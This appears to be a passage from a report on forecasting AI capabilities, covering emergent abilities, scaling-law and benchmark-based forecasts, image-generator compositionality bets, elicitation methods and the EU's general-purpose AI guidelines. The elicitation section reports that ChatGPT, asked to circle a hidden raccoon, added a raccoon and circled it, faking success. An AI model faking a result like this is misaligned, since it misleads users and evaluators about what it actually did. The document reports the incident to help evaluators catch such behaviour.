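If accuracy per step rises steadily from 0.90 to 0.99, success on a 10-step answer rises from 35% to 90%, and success on a 50-step answer rises from 0.5% to 61%. The second change looks like a new ability, although the model has only become more reliable at something it could already do. A short test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 60% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test and seeming to lack the skill entirely.

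Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps appeared when an answer had to be completely right. The same outputs improved smoothly with model size when scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer. With more test questions, the researchers also found that even the smallest models gave completely correct answers more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language-model tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics.

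This explains why many skills seem to appear suddenly, and Wei and colleagues had themselves noted that such scoring can hide gradual progress. But users usually need the whole answer, so for them the rise from 0.5% to 61% is a real change in what they can use the model for. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a route through a maze is useless if it crosses a wall.

Forecasting that change is also hard, because small errors in the predicted accuracy per step grow with the length of the task. If a forecaster expects 0.98 and the true figure is 0.99, they will predict a 36% chance of getting a 50-step answer right instead of 61%. The formula doesn't predict when the accuracy per step will improve.

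All-or-nothing scoring does not explain every jump. GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition jumped between the models with 6.7 and 13 billion weights. As a rough check, if every answer had three digits and errors were independent, accuracy per digit would have risen from about 0.49 to 0.82, which is still a large step for a doubling in size.

Multiple-choice tests provide stronger evidence, because the answer is a single choice and there are no per-step probabilities to multiply. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on MMLU, the 57-subject exam in the table above, and on a similar test, C-Eval, began to improve only once the pretraining loss fell below a certain point. This was true even when the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the right answer. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*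 (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also reports a jump on MMLU with a probability-based metric, and another on a test of common-sense questions.

Chance may also affect which skills a model acquires. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed only in their random seeds, and scored each by its highest loss on any token of the answer. This metric changes smoothly, but the models still fell into two clusters. If large language models behave the same way, a forecast for a single training run should give the probability that a skill appears, because it could appear in one run and not in another of the same size.

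### Predicting scores from computing power

The broadest recent test of skill forecasting covers thousands of language models from 2022 to 2026. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining, followed by the further training common at the time. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating existing models' scores to the computing power used to pretrain them, with 98% of the models scoring below the curve. They then checked whether the curves held for models released in the following months.

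On four benchmarks covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. Newer models beat the curve more often than expected on hard mathematics problems and, to a lesser extent, on a test of following instructions.

The two-point margin is limited evidence that the curve is accurate, because a curve drawn far too high would have 100% of models below it and still miss the target by only two points. Zhang and colleagues also used a measure that penalises curves for being too high as well as too low. On new models, the average penalty was about 21% smaller for their curve than for a flat line that ignored computing power. Computing power therefore helps to predict the best attainable scores, but a forecaster who ignored it would not have done far worse on these benchmarks.

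Such a forecast can quickly go out of date. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion weights rose from 3% to 94% over the period their data covers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends heavily on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Models that had only been pretrained came close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but fell well short of it in mathematics and instruction following, so later training can improve those skills more. A forecast based on pretraining alone is therefore more reliable for factual knowledge than for reasoning.

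### GPT-4's coding forecast

OpenAI made its forecast for one particular model before that model had finished training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a 10,000th of its computing power. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, using models with at most a 1,000th of the computing power. The second forecast used this formula:

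average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, C is the computing power used in training, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. Suppose k is 0.25 and a small model typically solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, so the average negative natural logarithm of its pass rate is about 4. With 1,000 times the computing power, that average falls to about 0.7, which means a typical pass rate of about 50%. The formula can produce a useful forecast from rare successes because pass rates of 2% and 0.2% are far apart on a logarithmic scale, though they would look almost the same on an ordinary graph.

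OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It says its forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method works only if every model solves each problem at least once in many attempts, so it cannot predict a skill that the smaller models never show.

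### Combining results from many models

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models to make a forecast. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used public models instead. Some developers get more skill from the same computing power than others, so a single curve relating computing power to skill would fit their models poorly. Ruan and colleagues therefore assumed that every model has a few underlying capabilities, which they estimated from its scores on standard benchmarks.

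They collected scores for 77 models from 21 families, a family being a developer's series of similar models in different sizes. They then looked for combinations of scores that captured most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together accounted for about 97%. With S for a model's list of capabilities and C for its computing power, the method uses two equations:

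log(error/(1 − error)) ≈ β · S + α

S ≈ θ × log C + ν

The first equation predicts the error rate on a new task from the capabilities, using the same constants β and α for all families. In the second, θ and ν differ between families because some use computing power more efficiently than others.

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the first equation to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The tasks included four that other researchers had called emergent, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Many of the weaker models scored only slightly above chance, but the predictions were much more accurate than ones based on computing power alone. They also published predictions in May 2024 and report that these remained accurate when checked that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights.

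These checks used the stronger models' own benchmark scores to estimate their capabilities, so they show that a forecaster can predict a model's performance on one task from its performance on others. For a model that doesn't exist yet, the forecaster also needs the second equation, which adds error. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in later models, with three combinations explaining about 95% of the variation. However, only the first combination rose clearly with computing power, so computing power may not predict well which skills will be above or below a model's general level.

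### Fine-tuning small models to detect a coming skill

Snell and colleagues tried to predict skills that the available models do not yet show. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to do better than chance at a higher loss, and therefore with less pretraining, than models that only receive a prompt. The more examples they used, the earlier the skill appeared. The method has four steps:

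1. Take copies of a small model saved at different points in its pretraining, none of which can do the task from a prompt.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different numbers of examples, down to a few hundred.
3. For each number of examples D, find the pretraining loss E at which performance starts to rise.
4. Fit a curve to these points and extend it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

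The curve has the form:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are fitted constants, and C does not stand for computing power. Snell and colleagues used a model with 3 billion weights to predict when skills would appear in models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the skill appeared. They also held back some of the saved copies to measure how early they could predict a skill. On MMLU, the skill appeared at 4.3 times the computing power the small models had used. The multiple was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

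An error of 0.1 nats matters more as models grow, because the same reduction in loss takes more computing power. Under the corrected scaling law described earlier, training with a hundred times Chinchilla's computing power would lower the loss by only about 0.09 nats. A forecast for a model of that size could therefore meet this standard and still be wrong about the computing power by a factor of a hundred.

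Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that Meta's Llama 2 models almost never solved. They predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta's largest Llama 2 had 70 billion, too few to test the prediction.

The method suits a developer or regulator who is worried about a known skill and has examples of it. It can't produce a list of unexpected skills, because somebody has to choose the task first. Snell and colleagues also don't know whether fine-tuning brings out something already present in the small model or speeds up learning that would have happened later. The same uncertainty applies to Vision Banana's tuning.

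### What correlated benchmark scores allow

If models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, a forecaster can use a model's known scores to estimate a skill that nobody has tested. The research organisation Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 means two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

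A correlation of 0.73 is strong, but if scores are normally distributed, knowing a model's score on one benchmark reduces the spread of its likely scores on another by only about a third. Combining many benchmarks gives a better estimate.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. This allows comparisons between models that took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

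Epoch also publishes a curve for each benchmark that turns an index value back into an expected score. These curves are S-shaped. In a simplified form, with s for the steepness of the curve:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−s × (index − difficulty)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2. A model with an index of 130 would be expected to score about 12%, and one with an index of 150 about 88%. A forecaster who thinks next year's best model will reach 150 can therefore estimate its score on this benchmark, if enough existing models have been tested on it.

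The index has limits even for language models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the size of a step on such a scale depends on the assumptions behind it, so a ten-point gain may not mean the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in scores that the common factor doesn't explain and finds a pattern named after Anthropic's Claude models. Two models with the same index can therefore have different strengths.

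### Why this may fail for a picture generator

The common factor depends on the systems and tests that researchers used to find it. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that different studies of language models have found one, two or three underlying factors. It attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models tested and to benchmark collections that cover too few kinds of task. If the number of factors varies even among language models, there is little reason to expect the same factors in a system that learned to draw.

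The models Ruan and colleagues studied had all learned from text, and many developers work on their models' knowledge, mathematics and programming at the same time. These skills may improve together partly because of how companies train language models. A picture generator with no language model could get much better at perspective without getting any better at algebra. It also can't take most of the tests used to estimate the common factor, because it can't answer in words.

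The benchmark results for video generators are another reason for caution. Generators that produced steadier pictures did not tend to follow instructions better, and training on one kind of puzzle helped little with others. Good scores for realism are therefore weak evidence that a generator can count or solve mazes.

The index may work better for a generator trained jointly on text and pictures, since its language skills could follow the usual pattern. But a forecaster would still have to check the equations on its drawings, because a model that can state an answer in text may fail to draw it. Alternatively, the forecaster could look for common factors in the scores of picture generators. Forecasts of any skill missing from those tests, such as translating a sentence in a photograph, would still be guesses.

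### How expert forecasts have fared

People can also forecast skills by judgement, using evidence that no formula includes. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. They could still have differed on the AI questions.

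In a later survey, the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. It published the results in February 2026, and by July it was claiming that AI models had already matched them. Both publications drew objections. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the findings in the full February report differ greatly from the institute's summary. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome.

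Dominus (2026) examined the July claim in *The Copier Line*, using results from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares forecasts by AI systems and people. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters receive the current market price for these questions. Of the 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than the market price and would have done better by copying it. None beat it by a convincing margin after a correction for the number of comparisons, though the AI system Cassi and the median superforecaster came close. This is compatible with the best AI system having caught up with people, but neither Cassi nor the median superforecaster clearly improved on the market price. The conclusion depends partly on the choice of metric, as it does with emergent abilities.

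Developers have both underestimated and overestimated how well larger models would perform at particular skills. GPT-3 did no better than chance at telling whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suggested that its design or its next-word training might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM, a larger model with the same general design, later succeeded at the task. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's score on the easiest programming problems was too high.

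Even a consistent trend can reverse. The Hindsight Neglect test checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on it as they got larger. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 did much better, whereas simple extrapolation would have predicted a further decline.

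## Forecasting what a system built for one task can do

Forecasts about drawing systems are rarer than forecasts about language models, but one had written terms, a deadline and a judge. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw almost any object, but it often combined objects wrongly. When Scott Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew most of the pieces but arranged them wrongly. This is a failure of compositionality, the ability to get both the parts of a description and the relations between them right.

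Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of these problems, and expected them to disappear after "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor thought this was naive. Truly solving the problem seemed to him "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building an AI with human-level intelligence.

### A bet about five pictures

The two men bet $100 on the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms, which used five scenes:

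- in stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- in digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, the best available generator would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win if at least three of the scenes had at least one picture that was right in every detail. If the two bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide. Each scene contains an unlikely relation, so a generator that defaults to the most common arrangement gets it wrong. For example, DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut.

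| Date | Generator | Scenes correct | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 claimed, 1 accepted | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | About 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly. Readers objected, so Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate the output of AI systems, asked ten of its raters to judge the pictures. They accepted the cat but split evenly on whether a globe near the llama's rump was a bell on its tail. When Surge asked people who had not seen the prompts to describe the pictures, nobody mentioned a farmer, a cathedral or a bell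 on a tail. Alexander withdrew his claim to have won and left the bet open.

He eventually won, but his "few months" estimate was badly wrong. By his own scoring, a generator first got three scenes right about 30 months after the bet, and no outside judge confirmed that result. Vitor's claim also held up poorly, because GPT-4o drew all five scenes on the first try and few people would say it had human-level intelligence.

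The evidence supports Alexander's reasoning better than his timing. The winning generator had learned from text and images together, and a larger text encoder had already helped Imagen produce images that matched their captions. But OpenAI changed much else between DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o, so we can't tell from the bet how much of the improvement came from language.

### Marcus's reply and Davis's tests

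Marcus accepted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won the bet and that GPT-4o was much better than DALL-E 2, but he objected to the larger claim that AI had mastered compositionality.

The prompts had been public for three years, so developers may have trained on them or paid people to produce similar examples. A model can pass a known test this way without acquiring the general skill. A few successes also don't show mastery, because many different mechanisms can produce the same correct picture. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms and the bear had two heads.

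He found half a dozen such failures in under an hour, all of them "evident even to a teenager". He predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models.

Marcus is right about mastery. Alexander's own post reports that GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a specified headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. The case that the bet's prompts leaked is weaker, because Marcus reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That scene is about as odd as the five in the bet but wasn't one of them, so memorising those prompts would not have been enough to draw it.

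The computer scientist Ernest Davis has the best record of how image generators handle the same prompts over time. For *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (Davis, 2024), he gave ChatGPT 17 requests that he and Marcus had first tried on image generators in 2022. He allowed three tries and explained the error after each wrong picture. ChatGPT failed on 11 of the 17. When Davis (2025) repeated the requests eight months later, it failed on four.

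| Request | November 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit with four ears | Failed | Right first time |
| Violin with strings but no bridge | Failed | Right first time |
| White bicycle with green wheels | Failed | Right first time |
| Aeroplane with eagle's wings in place of its own | Failed | Failed |
| White bicycle with no wheels | Failed | Failed, because the chain was wrong |

Davis's requests were also public, so leakage could explain part of this improvement. But a developer who had trained on his list would presumably have fixed the bicycle chain along with the wheels. A better check is to change the details of a public prompt and see whether the model still succeeds. Marcus did this in *What scaling does and doesn’t buy you*, where he altered the four-eared rabbit to test Google's first Nano Banana.

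### Image generators in 2026

Davis, in *Reports on Informal Experiments*, lists no image test after July 2025, so evidence about newer generators has to come from other people. The most systematic is Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*. The three researchers, who work at the company Perle, took about 7,000 written descriptions of real photographs and had a language model pick out the 48 hardest to draw. Each of four generators made one picture per description. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Pro wrote a weighted checklist for each picture, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the picture against it:

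score = 100 × (points earned − penalties) / points possible

Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 and FLUX.2, from the German company Black Forest Labs, scored 82.3. Ideogram 3.0 scored 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 scored 63.3. The top two lost points mainly for drawing the wrong number of objects and for broken or melted shapes.

One marked example shows how rough these scores are. FLUX.2 was asked to draw a mailbox shaped like a car, with a street address on its sign. It earned 44 of 54 points, losing ten because the mailbox did not look like a car. Penalties took away another 17, leaving 27 of 54, a score of 50. Six of those 17 points were for garbled letters in the address, although Gemini had also marked the address as exactly right. Without that penalty, the score would have been 61. Given such errors, a lead of 2.5 points is weak evidence that one generator is better, especially when a Google model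 is marking a Google generator.

The test also favours the generators in one respect. Its descriptions are detailed, but they come from real photographs, so a generator that draws the most plausible picture will often be right. Marcus and Davis instead choose scenes where the most plausible picture is wrong.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, can draw some of those scenes, including Marcus's old example of a horse riding an astronaut. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models on his blog, shows a picture from Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. The horse and the pelican were both well-known test prompts by then, but the combination was probably new.

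Failures are still easy to find. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, the blogger Keleher asked for a spider without its left front leg. The generator left off a different leg, and when he tried to correct it, he got a spider with five legs. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Marcus found that OpenAI's new generator had labelled a bicycle's big rear gear as a brake and placed a spoke label so that it pointed at empty space. He then asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, and found more faults.

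Marcus's prediction has held so far, with more than a year left, but the counterexamples are getting harder. He concedes that the average person could not draw the tandem correctly either, and seeing what is wrong with it takes some knowledge of bicycles. The spider would still meet his 2025 standard of an error that a teenager can see, but the tandem probably would not. His forecast has no rule for deciding between such cases. People argued about the colour of a basketball even under Alexander's forecast, which specified a number of scenes, a number of tries and a judge.

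Some researchers expect the failures to last. In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) argue that scaling up current designs alone will not produce real compositionality, partly because captions almost never state what is absent from a picture. That could plausibly explain why generators struggle with "no". But between Davis's two tests, ChatGPT learned to draw a violin without its bridge, so a shortage of such captions doesn't rule out learning the skill.

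### Elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, sampling or light training that evaluators use to find out what a model can do. An ordinary demonstration gives only a lower bound on a model's skill, because a different prompt, another try or some further training might turn a failure into a success.

Even ten failures don't prove that an image generator can't draw a scene. In January 2024, Surge AI found that none of DALL-E 3's ten llama pictures had a bell on the tail. If each picture has the same independent chance p of being right, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%. A generator that drew the llama correctly one time in five would fail all ten about 11% of the time. In Alexander's 2022 trial, Google's generator Parti got its third scene right on the eleventh picture, but only the first ten counted.

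Judging a system by the best of many tries, by contrast, overstates its reliability, as it did with Veo 3's mazes. Under the terms of the bet, DALL-E 3's cat and farmer each counted as one success, although nine of its ten cat pictures were right and only two of its farmer pictures were. A single request for the farmer would usually have produced a wrong picture.

Evaluators deal with these two problems in different ways, and the method determines what a score can predict.

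| What the evaluator does | Example | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one picture per prompt | Abdoli and colleagues | What a user gets from a first request |
| Makes ten pictures and counts every success | Surge AI | How often a single request works |
| Explains each error and allows three tries | Davis | What a patient user can get |
| Tries ten wordings of one request | Wiedemer and colleagues, on Veo 3 | How much an unlucky wording hides |
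| Trains the model briefly on the task | Gabeur and colleagues, on Vision Banana | What a developer could bring out or add |

The methods can give different answers for the same system. In Davis's 2025 test, ChatGPT got 11 of the 17 requests right on the first try and two more after corrections, so its success rate was 65% without corrections and 76% with them.

Evaluators also have to watch for systems that fake the result. Willison (2026) reports in *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?* that a reader of his blog gave ChatGPT a crowded picture in which he had failed to find a hidden raccoon, and asked it to circle the animal. ChatGPT returned the picture with a circle around a raccoon that had not been there before. Anyone who saw only the edited picture would have thought ChatGPT had found the hidden raccoon. To catch this, an evaluator has to compare the output with the original or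 know the answer beforehand.

### The European Commission's test for breadth

Regulators also have to forecast how broad a system's abilities are, often before anyone has tested it thoroughly. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose AI models to, among other things, document the model and publish a summary of its training data. The Act defines these models by their "significant generality" and their ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently, regardless of how a company markets them.

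The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this definition into something that a company can check. The Commission decided that it could not list every relevant skill, so it uses two facts about a model as a stand-in. It will normally treat a model as general-purpose if:

- training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, and
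- the model can generate language, as text or sound, or can turn text into images or video.

By a common approximation, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so a model with a billion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The draft set the threshold at 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its examples were the kind of academic research projects that the Act should not cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models at that level of computing power.

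The Commission thinks image and video generators usually have a narrower range of skills than language models, but it includes them because they can produce such varied pictures. It also allows exceptions for large models that turn out to be narrow and small ones that turn out to be broad. Its examples of narrow models, each trained with 10²⁴ operations, include systems that only transcribe speech, sharpen images, fill in missing parts of images, play chess or model the weather.

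Here is how the rule would sort some of the systems described earlier.

| System | Result under the rule | What tests found |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Not general-purpose | Each network plays one game |
| AIFS, the weather model | Not general-purpose | Forecasts the weather |
| GPT-3 with 175 billion weights (3.1 × 10²³ operations) | General-purpose | Reading, arithmetic and much else |
| GPT-3 with 13 billion weights (2.3 × 10²² operations) | Not general-purpose unless an exception applies | Over half of two-digit additions right |
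| A text-to-image model above the threshold | General-purpose unless an exception applies | Similar models can recognise objects and, after tuning, judge distances |

These results are mostly sensible. The rule separates AlphaZero and AIFS from GPT-3 without any testing, and it doesn't classify a picture generator as narrow just because of its name.

The exceptions are less convincing because each depends on a claim about everything else the model can do. The Commission says that a large speech transcriber is not general-purpose if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. Whisper looked like such a system until researchers got it to label sounds and translate out of English. Those extra skills probably don't amount to a wide range of tasks, but its documented commands gave no sign of them. Filling in missing parts of pictures is an even less reliable sign that a model is narrow,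 since Image GPT learned to tell objects apart by completing pictures.

The breadth of the training data would help to decide such cases. The Commission mentions it in one example, where it counts training on varied web text as further evidence that a language model is general-purpose. It could also consider the breadth of an image restorer's training data, since a restorer trained only on scans of old film has had much less opportunity to learn about the world than one trained on a large part of the web.

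Using computing power as the measure has two further weaknesses. First, developers keep getting more skill out of the same amount, so models below a fixed threshold will become increasingly capable. Second, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a model-maker's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. But light training can change what a model can usefully do by far more than the computing power involved suggests, as it did for the image editor that Han and colleagues trained on mazes.

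The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission has said it will revise them as the technology changes. It is unclear whether it has done so. The Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026. The later date may be a mistake, but a company near the threshold should check for a newer version.

### A worked forecast for a video tool

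A large video generator would probably count as general-purpose under the Commission's rule, but a forecaster can't infer from that whether it can do a particular task. To assess that, the forecaster can turn each premise of the argument into a question.

Suppose a company is about to release a video generator for making advertisements, and a forecaster wants to know whether it can also do written arithmetic. The forecaster sets the terms first, as in Alexander's bet. The test will use 100 new photographs of whiteboards, each showing an unfinished sum of two random two-digit numbers. The generator will make one video from each photograph, using it as the first frame and following an instruction to show a hand writing the answer. A video succeeds if the last frame shows the right number legibly and the original sum has not changed.

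**Is the skill in the data?** It almost certainly is if the company trained on web video, which includes school lessons and people adding up bills. The forecaster should ask for a sample of the data rather than rely on a description, because a description of GPT-2's training data would have missed the French in it. If the company trained only on its own library of advertisements, the skill might not be there.

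Learning to add barely lowers the loss on pixels, and it helps even less with video than with photographs. Once someone has written a digit, the network can copy it from one frame to the next, so knowing the sum only helps it predict the few frames in which the digit first appears. Addition lowers the loss much more on text, so the forecast depends heavily on whether the product contains a language model.

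**Can the interface express it?** A video can show a hand writing "83", and the answer is short enough for a language model to pass on in words. But the sum appears only in the photograph, so a language model that reads only the instruction cannot help. The forecaster should ask the company whether the language model also receives the first frame. Showing the hand writing the answer may be harder than finding the answer. In the examples from Marcus in *Image generation*, OpenAI's Sora failed to show a person writing a phrase in a daily planner, and Google's Veo showed the words on the page from the start.

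Nobody has tried to elicit the capability from this product, but tests of similar ones provide some evidence. Veo 3 failed at equations on a blackboard, but Sora 2 Pro did well on symbolic tasks in a later test by Han and colleagues. The newer result deserves more weight, although the two tests differed.

The forecaster can now put rough numbers on these answers. They are judgements, and another forecaster might reasonably choose others. If a language model sees the photograph, suppose that it has a 90% chance of passing on the right answer and that the video generator then has a 40% chance of writing it cleanly. The success rate is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. If no language model sees the photograph, the rate might be 2%. If the company won't say which design it uses, and the forecaster thinks the first is 70% likely, then:

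expected success rate = 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.02 ≈ 26%

A small trial would improve this forecast a lot. If the forecaster tries five sums and two succeed, the design without a language model becomes very unlikely, and the forecast rises to about 36%. If all five fail, the probability of the design with a language model falls, by Bayes' theorem, from 70% to about 22%, and the forecast falls to about 9%. Some chance remains because a generator with a 36% success rate would still fail all five about one time in nine. The forecaster should try other wordings before concluding that the skill is absent.

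All of these figures are for a single try. At a 36% success rate, a program that automatically used the first video would be wrong about two times out of three, but a user who can check the addition could make ten videos and keep a correct one.

A forecast for next year's version also depends on whether anyone will train it for the task. The maze results suggest that training on several thousand artificial whiteboards might be enough to make the model succeed reliably rather than occasionally. An advertising company has little reason to create this data, but if it releases the model's weights, a customer who wants a tool for teaching arithmetic could create the data and train the model.
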